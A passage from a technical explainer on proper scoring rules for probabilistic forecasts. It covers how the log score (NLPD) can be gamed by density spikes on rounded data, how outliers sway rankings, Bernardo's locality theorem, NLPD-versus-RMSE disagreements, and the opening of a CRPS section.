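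A noisy outcome lands in a spike 10⁻⁶ °C wide only about once in 100,000 cases, so the 10% of probability placed in the spikes almost never improves the score. The honest forecast scores 1.42, and the gamed forecast scores worse, at about 1.53.

The two repairs are closely related. Let $P$ be the probability that the forecast gives to the interval around $y$, and let $u$ be the noise. Averaging over the noise gives

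$$\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2} -\ln f(y+u)\,du \;\ge\; -\ln\left(\frac{1}{h}\int_{-h/2}^{h/2} f(y+u)\,du\right) = -\ln P + \ln h.$$

The inequality holds because minus the logarithm is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Theis and colleagues use this argument for pixels, where $h = 1$. Apart from the constant ln $h$, the expected noisy score can't be better than the interval score. *Flow++* (2019) points out that a model trained on such noisy data can't improve its score by collapsing onto the discrete values.

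The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the density is flat within the interval, so the noisy score penalizes any unevenness there, even though the records contain no information about it. This is why the gamed forecast loses 0.105 nats under noise but only 0.011 under interval scoring. The penalty is negligible for smooth forecasts that are much wider than the rounding interval. It matters for coarse data such as small counts, where the best forecast under the noisy score is a step function and a smooth curve is penalized for varying within each interval.

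Noise also makes the score random. In the example, it changes the honest forecast's individual log scores by only about 0.03 nats, which is small compared with their standard deviation of 0.71. For a forecast narrower than the rounding interval, the noise can determine the score. The evaluator can average over many draws or compute the average exactly. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, list a version that smooths the target with a kernel, a narrow probability distribution that replaces the single recorded value.

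The noise an evaluator adds to pixel values may not match the noise a model was trained on. Diffusion models learn to generate images by reversing a gradual addition of Gaussian noise, so they learn a distribution with a little Gaussian noise around each pixel value. The evaluator, however, tests them with uniform noise. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) says that this mismatch worsens the measured likelihood. Researchers can instead train a second model to choose the noise, and *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* found that a flexible noise model consistently improved the likelihoods. But the extra model adds computation and is hard to train, according to the 2023 paper.

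### Limiting the height or the width

A contest could bound the score by forbidding densities above some maximum, but most of the exploit would still work. With a maximum of 10 per °C, a forecaster can add spikes that reach a height of 10 at all 61 values. If each is 10⁻⁶ °C wide, they need only 0.06% of the probability, and the NLPD is about −2.3. Even a maximum of 0.4, just above the honest curve's peak, lets the forecaster score 0.93 instead of 1.42, because the density can be close to 0.4 at every recorded value, as though each were the most likely temperature. A maximum also prevents forecasters from expressing justified confidence when the outcome is predictable to within a tiny range.

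A minimum width works better, because a high density then requires a large share of the probability. If each share of the 10% must cover an interval 0.1 °C wide, the 61 spikes merge into a low platform from −3.05 to 3.05 °C, and the gamed forecast scores 1.43.

The simplest way to enforce a minimum is to turn every forecast into a histogram with fixed bins. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) do this with equal-width bins for the density-dependent scores in *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data. They note that this effectively smooths the forecasts.

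The bins must suit the rounding, though. Bins much narrower than the rounding step still allow spikes. Bins 0.15 °C wide would alternately contain two recorded values and one. A forecaster could exploit this by shifting probability towards the fuller bins, gaining a small but unearned advantage of about 0.06 nats. When each bin is exactly one rounding interval, the method is the same as interval scoring apart from a constant. Binning also removes the advantage of forecasts that were sharper than the bins for good reasons.

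### Removing or separating the repeated values

An evaluator can also avoid the problem by excluding data sets whose targets take only a few distinct values, as Landsgesell and colleagues do. This requires no change to the score, but it excludes ratings, small counts and other quantities that people want to forecast. It can also miss data sets that have the problem. The Gaze targets could take up to 879 different values, and Kohonen and Suomela's spikes still improved their score. Daily rainfall can take a great many values but repeat only one of them often.

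For outcomes like rainfall, the evaluator can let forecasters state probabilities for certain exact values and a density for everything else. A forecast might give a 60% chance to exactly zero and spread the remaining 40% over positive amounts. The score is

$$
\begin{cases}
-\ln p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is one of the listed values,}\\
-\ln f(y) & \text{otherwise,}
\end{cases}
$$

where the probabilities $p$ and the area under $f$ together add up to 1. On a dry day this forecast scores −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and a spike in the density near zero can't improve that. *Additive Density Regression* (2025) fits models with a likelihood that separates discrete and continuous values in this way, and Gressmann and colleagues include the same kind of split among their methods for mixed outcomes.

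The mixed score is strictly proper if the list contains every value that has a positive probability. The proof is the same as for the ordinary log score, with a sum over the listed values added to the integral over the rest. But the evaluator has to draw up the list in advance, and a forecaster can exploit any omission. If a faulty gauge often reports 99.9 mm and that value isn't listed, a forecaster who notices can put a spike of density there. Rain gauges also round the positive amounts, so the evaluator would need to score those by interval.

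## Why can a single bad miss decide an NLPD ranking?

A log score can be arbitrarily high, so one bad miss can outweigh all the other cases in the average. A forecast that gives zero density to even one observed outcome has an infinite NLPD, which was Langford's objection to the 2006 contest. Log scores can also be arbitrarily low, which is why density spikes work.

A Gaussian forecast has some density everywhere, so its score is always finite, but the score grows with the square of the miss. If an outcome is $z$ of the forecast's standard deviations from the mean, the score is $z^2/2$ nats higher than for an outcome at the mean. A miss of 2 standard deviations adds 2 nats, a miss of 10 adds 50, and a miss of 60 adds 1,800.

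### One bad record in a thousand

Suppose two forecasters, P and Q, issue Gaussian forecasts of the noon temperature on 1,000 days. Both centre every forecast correctly, and the true standard deviation is 1 °C. P correctly states 1 °C, while Q states 2 °C. On 999 days the temperature follows the true distribution. On the remaining day both forecasts are centred on 15 °C, but the recorded temperature is 75 °C.

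| | P (states 1 °C) | Q (states 2 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log score on the 999 ordinary days | 1.42 | 1.74 |
| Log score on the bad day | 1,800.9 | 451.6 |
| NLPD over all 1,000 days | 3.22 | 2.19 |

Q wins by a full nat, although P scored 0.32 nats per day better on the ordinary days. A miss of 30 °C would have been enough to put Q ahead. P would need about 4,240 ordinary days to make up for the 60 °C miss.

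Q gave no useful warning of the bad day. Its density at 75 °C was about 10⁻¹⁹⁶ per °C, and P's was about 10⁻⁷⁸². Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that computes the density before taking its logarithm would round P's density to zero and report an infinite NLPD.

### Unstable averages

Suppose such records occur at random, once in 1,000 days on average. A test set of 1,000 days then has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case P wins by about 0.32 nats. If it contains at least one, Q wins. Two test sets drawn from the same source could therefore easily produce different winners.

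The usual margin of two standard errors helps only when the test set includes a bad record. With one bad record, Q leads by 1.03 ± 2.70 nats, so a careful organiser would see that the ranking isn't settled. With none, P leads by 0.32 ± 0.03 nats, and the organiser couldn't tell from the scores that another test set could reverse the ranking.

Some outcomes have tails so heavy that the standard error is meaningless. A Gaussian forecast's log score rises with the squared error, so the score's variance is finite only if the fourth power of the error has a finite average. That average is infinite when outcomes follow a Student t-distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian) with three degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails. The NLPD still converges, but slowly and with occasional large jumps. With two degrees of freedom or fewer, every Gaussian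 forecast has an infinite expected score.

An outlier can also make the score hard to compute. Bayesian forecasters often obtain a predictive density by averaging over many random draws of a model's parameters. For an outcome far in the tail, a few draws supply nearly all of the average, so the result depends on whether the sample includes them. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, show that in a simple Gaussian model the error grows roughly exponentially with the squared distance of the outlier. The estimated NLPD is also too high on average, because the logarithm of the estimated density is too low on average even though the density itself is right on average.

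One test used 200 quarters of data to choose how strongly to shrink the coefficients in a model of US growth, inflation and interest rates. In five runs that differed only in their random draws, the standard method chose settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. Much of the variation came from the third quarter of 1980, when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve was fighting inflation and the interest rate fell unexpectedly. Even with 20,000 draws, that quarter alone could shift the total log score by 4 or 5 nats, a difference that statisticians conventionally count as strong evidence for one model over another.

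Gustafsson and Villani remove the computational noise by not estimating a tail density at all. They take the log density that the model gives to the whole data set and subtract the log density it gives to the training data, which yields the same total score. With this method, four of the five runs gave 0.55 and the other gave 0.50. P's score in the temperature example has no such noise, but the bad day still decides the ranking.

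### The pressure to fatten tails

Doubling the standard deviation reduces the penalty for a bad day, but it worsens the average score on ordinary days more than necessary. P could instead keep 99.9% of the probability in the correct Gaussian and spread the other 0.1% evenly over the range from 100 °C below the centre to 100 °C above it. This would worsen the score by 0.001 nats on an ordinary day and reduce the penalty on the bad day from 1,801 nats to 12.2. P's NLPD would be 1.43, much better than Q's.

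A t-distribution has a similar effect because its log score grows with the logarithm of the distance rather than its square. With five degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 °C, it scores 1.45 on ordinary days and 20.7 on the bad day, giving an NLPD of 1.47. Gustafsson and Villani found that errors with this distribution also stabilised the standard estimate for 1980.

Entrants who expect to be scored by NLPD therefore have good reason to give their predictions fatter tails, as Murray and Snelson did by leaving some probability on unlikely clusters. Whether this improves the forecasts depends on what causes the extreme values. If a clerk typed 75 °C when the reading was 15 °C, P's extra 0.1% accounts for typing errors rather than real variation in temperature.

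### Patches

Evaluators have several ways to limit the damage. All of those below put P ahead of Q:

| Method | P | Q | Still proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain NLPD | 3.22 | 2.19 | Yes |
| Cap each log score at 5 | 1.42 | 1.74 | No |
| Drop each forecaster's worst case | 1.42 | 1.74 | No |
| Take the median log score | 1.15 | 1.67 | No |
| Forecasters add the 0.1% tail themselves | 1.43 | 1.75 | Yes |
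| Treat all misses beyond 10 °C as one event | 1.47 | 1.75 | Yes |

If the score is capped at 5, P's honest forecast gets the same score for every miss larger than 2.86 °C. P can then take the 0.43% of probability it gives to those misses and spread it over the rest of the curve, which improves the score by about 0.004 nats on nearly every day. The cap therefore slightly rewards P for giving zero probability to temperatures that could occur. More generally, MacKay (2025) states in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a nonlinear function of a proper score is usually improper.

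Clipping is safer for forecasts of yes-or-no events. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores the confidence of AI agents, clips every stated probability to the range from 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁶ before taking the logarithm, so the penalty for any one case is at most 13.8 nats. The two clipped probabilities still add up to 1. The rule stays proper but is no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster whose true belief is below 10⁻⁶ can't do better than to report it but does equally well with any other report below 10⁻⁶. Raising every low density to a minimum, as the cap of 5 does in effect, instead gives the forecaster extra density without lowering it anywhere else.

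If the evaluator dropped each forecaster's worst cases, Kohonen and Suomela's one misplaced Stereopsis case would not have counted against them. But this rule rewards overconfidence. When the worst 5% of cases are dropped, an honest forecaster with a standard deviation of 1 °C scores 1.298, while one who claims 0.87 °C gets a better (lower) score of 1.281. Dropping the same cases for everyone doesn't help if the evaluator picks them by their outcomes, because forecasters can then move probability away from outcomes that will never count.

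The median is the easiest to exploit. A forecaster can put a flat density on the middle of the distribution, just wide enough to cover slightly more than half of the outcomes. The median score is then about 0.30, compared with 1.15 for the honest forecast, even though almost half of the outcomes fall where the forecast assigned zero density.

*Changing the forecasts.* Gressmann and colleagues analyse the mixture that P used above. For outcomes between 0 and 1, mixing in a share $\epsilon$ of a uniform distribution caps the score for any case at $-\ln\epsilon$ and worsens no case by more than $-\ln(1-\epsilon)$. The evaluator could instead build the mixture into the score, which would give the same numbers. But a forecaster who knew this would subtract the added uniform part beforehand, so the score would be improper. Gressmann and colleagues therefore prefer to treat the mixture as part of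 the forecast.

*Censoring.* The evaluator chooses a region $A$ in advance and scores a forecast by

$$
\begin{cases}
-\ln f(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is in } A,\\
-\ln(\text{probability the forecast gave to everything outside } A) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, prove that a strictly proper rule censored in this way remains strictly proper with respect to $A$, meaning that only a forecast with the true density inside $A$ and the true total probability outside it gets the best expected score. If $A$ covers everything within 10 °C of the centre, the penalty for the bad day is 52.5 nats for P and 14.4 for Q, and it would be the same if the record had shown 750 °C. A forecaster who gave the outside no probability would still get an infinite penalty on that day.

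Many economists avoid this problem by using the CRPS, which also ranks P first. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) prefers it to the log score partly because it is less sensitive to outliers. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025) cites the same advantage but reports both scores.

### The case for an unlimited penalty

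A forecaster who gives an event zero probability is saying that it can't happen. If it does happen, no number of good forecasts can offset the error. A proper score can carry such a penalty, because Gneiting and Raftery's theory of scores for categories allows an infinite one, but only for an event that the forecaster gave zero probability. A forecaster can avoid this penalty by never giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which MacKay cites as Cromwell's rule. The rule is named after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 pleaded with the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

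Betting gives the penalty a concrete meaning. Divide the temperature scale into narrow intervals, and let Q act as a bookmaker who offers fair odds by Q's own probabilities. P stakes all their wealth every day, splitting it among the intervals in proportion to P's probabilities. If the temperature lands in an interval to which P gave probability $p$ and Q gave $q$, P had staked a share $p$ and receives $1/q$ for each unit staked. P's wealth is multiplied by $p/q$, and

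$$\ln\frac{p}{q} = (-\ln q) - (-\ln p),$$

which is Q's log score minus P's. A bettor who gives zero probability to what happens has staked nothing on it and is bankrupt. MacKay argues that an infinite penalty is accurate in this situation.

A bettor who uses P sees their wealth grow by about 37% on each ordinary day. The bad day then multiplies it by e⁻¹³⁴⁹, leaving about 10⁻⁴⁴⁸ of the original stake. The NLPD ranks P and Q correctly for such a bettor.

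MacKay notes, however, that this way of staking is quite risky and that bettors commonly hold back a fixed fraction as cash. If P keeps a fraction $c$, the day's multiplier becomes $c + (1-c)p/q$, which can't fall below $c$. P would get the same multiplier by staking everything on a mixture of the two forecasts, with weight $c$ on Q's. Keeping half in cash would limit the loss on the bad day to half of P's wealth. So the betting argument supports an unlimited penalty for the forecast that someone actually stakes everything on, and a prudent bettor would stake on a forecast with fatter tails than P's.

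The third argument concerns rare, costly events. Suppose one forecaster gave a flood a chance of one in a thousand, another gave it one in a million, and the flood came. Their log scores are 6.9 and 13.8. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so it can't exceed 1. It gives them 0.998 and 0.999998. A bounded score like this hardly separates the two forecasters, although someone deciding whether to build a flood wall would have wanted to know which one to believe.

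The severe penalty doesn't make the NLPD a good test of tails in general. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, for proper scores broadly, any distribution has another with a different kind of tail whose expected score is as close as one likes. An evaluator who cares mainly about extremes can reverse the censoring, taking $A$ to be the tail and lumping the ordinary outcomes together. De Punder and colleagues applied such scores to financial risk, inflation and climate data, and their tests typically singled out a smaller set of best forecasts than tests based on other ways of focusing a score.

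### Model error or data error

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of misses. The interest rate really did fall in 1980, and a Gaussian model that gave the fall almost no probability was wrong about how the economy behaves. The t-distributed version shows that a forecaster could have allowed for it. The Gaussian model therefore deserves a large penalty, and dropping the quarter would hide its fault.

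A noon temperature of 75 °C is an error in the data, and P's forecast of the weather was right. The evaluator should correct the record or remove it for every entrant, based on evidence independent of the forecasts, such as the station's original log or readings from neighbouring stations. A huge log score is a good reason to check a record, but the evaluator shouldn't delete the record because of the score alone, since a real surprise can produce one too.

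Whether to leave extreme periods out of the score can depend on what the forecasts are for. Gustafsson and Villani end their data in 2019 to avoid the extreme movements of the pandemic, and they describe how to subtract such periods from the total score. Although the pandemic figures were not recording errors, leaving them out is reasonable for choosing a model of ordinary business cycles, but not for a bank that wants to know whether it would survive the next such shock.

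## Why does the NLPD ignore how far off the forecast was?

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict how many days a car repair will take. Both spread 20% of their probability evenly over 9.5 to 10.5 days. A spreads the other 80% over 10.5 to 11.5 days, while B spreads it over 100 to 101 days. The repair takes 10 days.

Both forecasts have a density of 0.2 per day at the outcome, so both get a log score of −ln 0.2 = 1.61, even though A's expected repair time is about 11 days and B's is about 100. The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the density at the outcome. As long as the density at 10 days stays the same, a forecaster can move the remaining 80% of the probability anywhere without changing the score.

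Recording more similar repairs won't break the tie between A and B if they all take between 9.5 and 10.5 days. The NLPD separates the two forecasts only when an outcome falls where their densities differ. If one repair takes 11 days, A scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 and B's score is infinite. A scores better because its density at 11 days is higher. B's score would still be infinite if it had put the 80% on 12 to 13 days instead of 100 to 101.

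### Why Gaussian forecasts hide this

The log score of a Gaussian forecast clearly does get worse as the outcome moves away from the centre. This is because a Gaussian's height falls with distance in a fixed way, so its density at the outcome depends on how far away the centre was. If every forecast has the same standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{NLPD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2},$$

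and the NLPD ranks forecasters exactly as the mean squared error does. With a standard deviation of one day, a Gaussian centred on 11 days scores 1.42 for the 10-day repair, and one centred on 100 days scores 4,051. The sensitivity to distance comes from the shape of the forecast rather than from the scoring rule.

The link between the NLPD and the forecast's distance from the outcome weakens when forecasters choose their own widths. If the outcome is 10 days, a Gaussian centred on 11 days with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 11.8, which is worse than the 3.72 for one centred on 20 days with a standard deviation of 10. The link can disappear when forecasters also choose the shape, as with histograms, mixtures or sets of quantiles. Murray and Snelson's ten-peaked forecasts could therefore have the best NLPD on Stereopsis and the worst MSE.

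### Bernardo's theorem

An evaluator who wants a score to be both local and proper has almost no choice. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, studied rules that use only the outcome and the forecast's density there. As Gneiting and Raftery state the result, every such rule that is proper and sufficiently smooth has the form

$$S(F, y) = -a \ln f(y) + c(y),$$

where $a$ is a constant that can't be negative and $c$ depends only on the outcome. Strict propriety requires $a$ to be positive. Neither $a$ nor $c$ can then affect a ranking, since $a$ only sets the unit and $c(y)$ adds the same amount to every forecaster's score.

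The theorem also covers forecasts of categories, such as which of several candidates will win an election. There must be more than two possible outcomes, according to *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011).

The proof is easiest to follow for categories. Let the score be $s(p_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs, where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave it, and let $q_i$ be the true probabilities. The expected score is $\sum_i q_i\, s(p_i)$. Moving a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ from outcome 1 to outcome 2 changes this by about

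$$\varepsilon\left[q_2\, s'(p_2) - q_1\, s'(p_1)\right].$$

If the rule is proper, no such move can improve on the honest forecast, in either direction. The bracket must therefore be zero when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$:

$$q_1\, s'(q_1) = q_2\, s'(q_2).$$

This has to hold whatever the true probabilities are. With three or more outcomes, $q_1$ and $q_2$ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1, because the other outcomes take up the rest. So $p\,s'(p)$ has the same value at any two such numbers. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more, such as 0.7 and 0.8, can't both appear in one forecast, but each can appear with 0.1, so $p\,s'(p)$ has the same value at both. Hence $p\,s'(p)$ is a constant, $-a$. Dividing by $p$ gives $s'(p) = -a/p$, so $s(p)$ is $-a\ln p$ plus a constant.

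The linear score fails because it violates the same condition. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so $q\,s'(q) = -q$, which varies with $q$. Under the log score, extra probability on a likely outcome improves the score more often but by less each time, and the two effects cancel exactly.

For densities, $f(y)$ replaces $p$ and the reasoning is similar. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof that starts from the general formula linking a proper score to the expected score of a correct forecast.

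### Why two outcomes are an exception

With only two outcomes, $q_2$ must be $1 - q_1$, and the condition becomes

$$q\, s'(q) = (1-q)\, s'(1-q).$$

This ties each probability to its complement and to nothing else. Take any positive, continuous function $h$ that has the same value at $p$ and $1-p$, and let $s'(p) = -h(p)/p$. The slope of the expected score is then

$$\frac{h(p)\,(p-q)}{p(1-p)},$$

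which is negative when $p$ is below the true $q$ and positive when it is above, so the honest report is best. Setting $h = 1$ gives the log score, and $h = 2p(1-p)$ gives the Brier score, $(1-p)^2$. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the analytic rules of this kind by a formula with an unlimited number of constants to choose.

Locality means little for a yes-or-no forecast. The probability given to what happened determines the probability given to what didn't, so every score is local. There is also only one other outcome, so near misses can't be distinguished from far ones.

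### Non-local scores that also ignore distance

Giving up locality doesn't by itself make a score sensitive to distance. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes a family of proper rules that combine a function of the density at the outcome with a term that depends on the whole forecast. One member is the quadratic score,

$$-2f(y) + \int f(x)^2\, dx.$$

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, call this the Proper Linear Score, because adding the integral makes the linear score proper. For A and B, the integral is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, so both forecasts score −0.4 + 0.68 = 0.28. The integral measures how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of where it is concentrated.

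Gneiting and Raftery criticize the log, quadratic and spherical scores because none of them gives credit for high probability on values close to the outcome. (The spherical score is $-f(y)$ divided by the square root of $\int f(x)^2\,dx$.) Gneiting and Raftery think sensitivity to distance is particularly desirable when forecasts tend to have several peaks.

### Rules that also use the slope of the density

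Bernardo's theorem covers rules that look only at the height of the density. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, allow a local rule to use the density's derivatives at the outcome too. The log score has order zero because it uses none. The best-known rule of order two is the Hyvärinen score,

$$2\,\frac{f''(y)}{f(y)} - \left(\frac{f'(y)}{f(y)}\right)^2,$$

which for a Gaussian forecast equals $(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^4 - 2/\sigma^2$. Ehm and Gneiting characterize all the proper local rules of order two for a broad class of smooth densities, and there are many. Waghmare and Ziegel report that no local rules of odd order exist.

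Multiplying $f$ by a constant leaves the Hyvärinen score unchanged, so a researcher can score a model without working out the constant that makes the total area under $f$ equal to 1. For some machine-learning models, finding that constant takes too much computation.

Scores that also use the density's slope and curvature at the outcome still ignore distance, since these describe only the outcome's immediate surroundings. Such scores can even lose information that the log score keeps. Ehm and Gneiting give an example in which the density has one lump on each side of the origin and falls to zero between them. The Hyvärinen score is the same however the forecaster divides the probability between the two lumps, so a forecast that puts 1% on the correct side scores the same as one that puts 99% there.

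Ehm and Gneiting exclude such densities by requiring the density to be positive everywhere, but forecasts with widely separated peaks have nearly the same problem. In the earlier example with Gaussian clusters at 205 and 220, the Hyvärinen score for an outcome of 220 is almost the same whether the forecaster gave the 220 cluster 90% or 10%.

### The argument for locality

Bernardo started from the premise that scientists typically have no clear idea of the utility of their results. If nobody can say how much harm a wrong conclusion would do, an evaluator needs some other basis for a score. Bernardo proposed judging a scientist's conclusions by considering "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value" (quoted in Ehm and Gneiting).

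The argument's premise is that a forecast should be judged on the evidence, which is the event that happened. The repair took 10 days, so 11 days and 100 days are both outcomes that didn't happen.

The second premise is that an event tests a forecast only through the probability the forecast gave to it. A said that 11 days was likely, and B said that 100 days was likely. The repair took about 10 days, which each had given a 20% chance. On this view, the outcome doesn't test how each forecaster divided the remaining 80%.

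Forecasts that gave the outcome the same density should therefore get the same score. If the evaluator also wants honest reports to score best, the log score is the only option, by Bernardo's theorem.

Bayes' rule supports the second premise. Suppose a judge is sure that either A's or B's distribution is correct and considers them equally likely. Seeing a 10-day repair multiplies the odds by the ratio of the densities, 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the judge learns nothing about which forecaster is right. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that the log score is the only scoring rule consistent with this use of likelihoods, and criticises non-local scores for sometimes preferring the forecast that gave the outcome less probability.

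But the judge in this example knows that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. A more realistic judge would suspect that both are wrong. This judge would take a 10-day repair as evidence that similar repairs take roughly 10 days, so 11 days would become more plausible for the next one, while 100 days would become little more so. The outcome is therefore also evidence about the probabilities each forecast gave to other durations, because the judge already knows that nearby durations tend to have similar probabilities.

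Bröcker and Smith point out that someone who knows the subject may expect any sensible forecast to be smooth, although a finite set of outcomes can never confirm or refute this. The evaluator can either accept only smooth forecasts or add a penalty for roughness, which makes the score non-local. They find locality desirable, but consider the case for it "less compelling" than the case for propriety.

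Errors in the recorded outcome are another reason to consider the forecast's density near that outcome as well as at it. If the instrument is noisy, Bröcker and Smith propose blurring each forecast with the known distribution of the noise and scoring the blurred forecast at the recorded value. Suppose the garage's records have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one day, and the recorded value is 10 days. A's blurred density at 10 is then 0.270, because it now includes some of the probability just above 10.5, while B's is 0.077. Their log scores are 1.31 and 2.57. However, the method rewards nearness only on the scale of the noise. If A had put the 80% on 20 to 21 days, A would again have tied with B.

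### The objection from near misses

Most people who use forecasts lose less from a small error than from a large one. Suppose the car's owner has to book a replacement in advance, and each day too many or too few costs the same amount. The best booking is then the median of the forecast. Forecasts A and B get the same log score, even though an owner who trusts A books 10.9 days and is wrong by 0.9, while one who trusts B books 100.4 days and is wrong by 90.4.

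A forecast that is wrong by one degree is usually more useful than one that is wrong by twenty. According to Gneiting and Raftery, atmospheric scientists objected to scores that ignore this difference as early as 1969 and proposed scores that are sensitive to distance.

How far off a forecast was doesn't always matter. A gambler who must name the exact winning number loses the same amount whether the guess is off by 1 or by 20.

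When the evaluator knows the user's losses, they can build the score from them. In the method given in *Proper local scoring rules*, the user takes the action that is best according to the forecast, and the resulting loss is the forecast's score. Such a score is always proper, since a user who acts on the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. For the car's owner, the score is the absolute error of the median, which is 0.9 for A and 90.4 for B. This score isn't strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's median.

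The disagreement is therefore mainly about what to do when the consequences of errors are unknown. Under Bernardo's principle, not knowing them is a reason to disregard distance. That seems too strong for quantities like temperatures, durations and prices. An evaluator may not know how much harm an error does and still be confident that, for nearly every user, being wrong by 90 days is worse than being wrong by one.

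### How proper scores disagree about wrong forecasts

Strict propriety can't be used to settle the argument, because the true distribution gets the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. The choice of rule matters only when none of the forecasts being compared is the true distribution. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that any criterion for choosing among these rules must come from the ways real forecasters depart from the ideal.

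Each strictly proper score has its own measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. All these measures are zero at the truth itself, but they can put two wrong forecasts in a different order. Du gives an example in which outcomes follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster gets the mean right but states a standard deviation that is too large by some factor, and another states one that is too small by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the expected scores are:

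| Score | Correct forecast (1) | Too wide (2) | Too narrow (0.5) | Better wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.419 | 1.737 | 2.226 | Too wide |
| Quadratic | −0.282 | −0.216 | −0.149 | Too wide |
| Spherical | −0.531 | −0.475 | −0.475 | Tie |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.656 | 0.610 | Too narrow |

Du warns against concluding from this example that each score always prefers wide or narrow forecasts.

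Machete compares forecasts whose errors are equal and opposite. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 50%. The Brier score rates them equally, since both are off by 20 percentage points. The 50% forecast gets the better expected log score, 0.693 against 0.765, while the 90% forecast gets the better expected spherical score. Machete proves that the log score generally ranks the more uncertain forecast in such a pair higher, while the spherical score ranks it lower.

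### When the NLPD and the RMSE disagree

Deshpande and colleagues built two experiments in which the NLPD and the root mean squared error (RMSE) don't improve together. Researchers often report both scores and may expect a model that improves on one to improve on the other.

In the first experiment, Deshpande and colleagues fitted two Gaussian processes to 100 training points from the sine wave $\sin(2x)$, for $x$ between −5 and 5, plus Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1. One model assumed a periodic curve, but the researchers fixed its noise variance at 1.6, sixteen times too large. The other assumed only a smooth curve, and its noise variance was learned from the data. This second model missed the wave almost completely and predicted its default value of zero, with a wide band around it.

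On 10,000 test points, the periodic model had an RMSE of 0.355 and the smooth model 0.737, yet the smooth model had a substantially better NLPD. The periodic model scored worse because of the width it was forced to use. If each model had predicted Gaussians with a constant width matched to its own errors, the periodic model's NLPD would have been better by about ln(0.737/0.355) = 0.73 nats.

This experiment shows that a model with an accurate mean can still have a poor NLPD if its stated uncertainty is badly wrong. The periodic model deserved its NLPD penalty for the width of its predictive distribution, which doesn't affect the RMSE because the RMSE uses only the mean. A user who wanted a single best guess should still have chosen the periodic model.

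Since the researchers set that width by hand, one might suspect that fitting every parameter properly would remove the conflict. The second experiment rules this out. Deshpande and colleagues generated 100,000 training points with $x$ between 0 and 25 and $y$ scattered around $x$ according to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The standard deviation was 1. They fitted two models by maximum likelihood:

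- The Gaussian model used a line through the origin, which is correct, with Gaussian noise, which is not.
- The Laplace model used the correct kind of noise, but its line had to cross the vertical axis at 0.45 instead of 0.

On 395,000 test points, the results were:

| | Gaussian model | Laplace model |
|---|---|---|
| Test log-likelihood per case | −1.420 | −1.389 |
| NLPD | 1.420 | 1.389 |
| RMSE | 1.000 | 1.025 |

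The Laplace model had the higher likelihood, but the Gaussian model had the lower RMSE. Chance can't explain either difference, since the standard errors of the log-likelihoods were only 0.002 and the 95% confidence intervals for the RMSEs didn't overlap.

The true distribution would have had an NLPD of 1.347. The Gaussian model's NLPD was about 0.07 nats per case higher because its noise shape was wrong, and the Laplace model's was about 0.04 higher because its line was wrong. The RMSE depends on a model's line but not on its noise shape. So the second experiment shows that the two criteria can disagree even with plentiful data and fully fitted models, as long as each model is wrong in a different way.

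In both results, the log score correctly favored the distribution closer to the truth in the Kullback–Leibler sense. All four models issued forecasts with a single peak, so neither result depends on misplaced probability like B's. Deshpande and colleagues say the disagreement matters little to someone who cares about the log-likelihood itself, but does matter to someone who uses it as a stand-in for a different loss.

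They also point out that two distributions can be close in the Kullback–Leibler sense while their means and variances are arbitrarily far apart. Suppose the truth is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster moves 0.1% of the probability to values around one million. This worsens the expected log score by only 0.001 nats, but it shifts the forecast's mean from 0 to 1,000. Locality is responsible here, because the score would worsen by about the same amount if the forecaster had moved that 0.1% to values around ten.

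Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing a score that suits the purpose, such as squared error for someone who needs an accurate mean. Squared error would penalize the stray 0.1%, but it ignores the rest of the distribution's shape. The CRPS accounts for both shape and distance, and it ranks A far ahead of B.

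## How does the CRPS compare distribution functions?

The continuous ranked probability score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\right]^2 dx,$$

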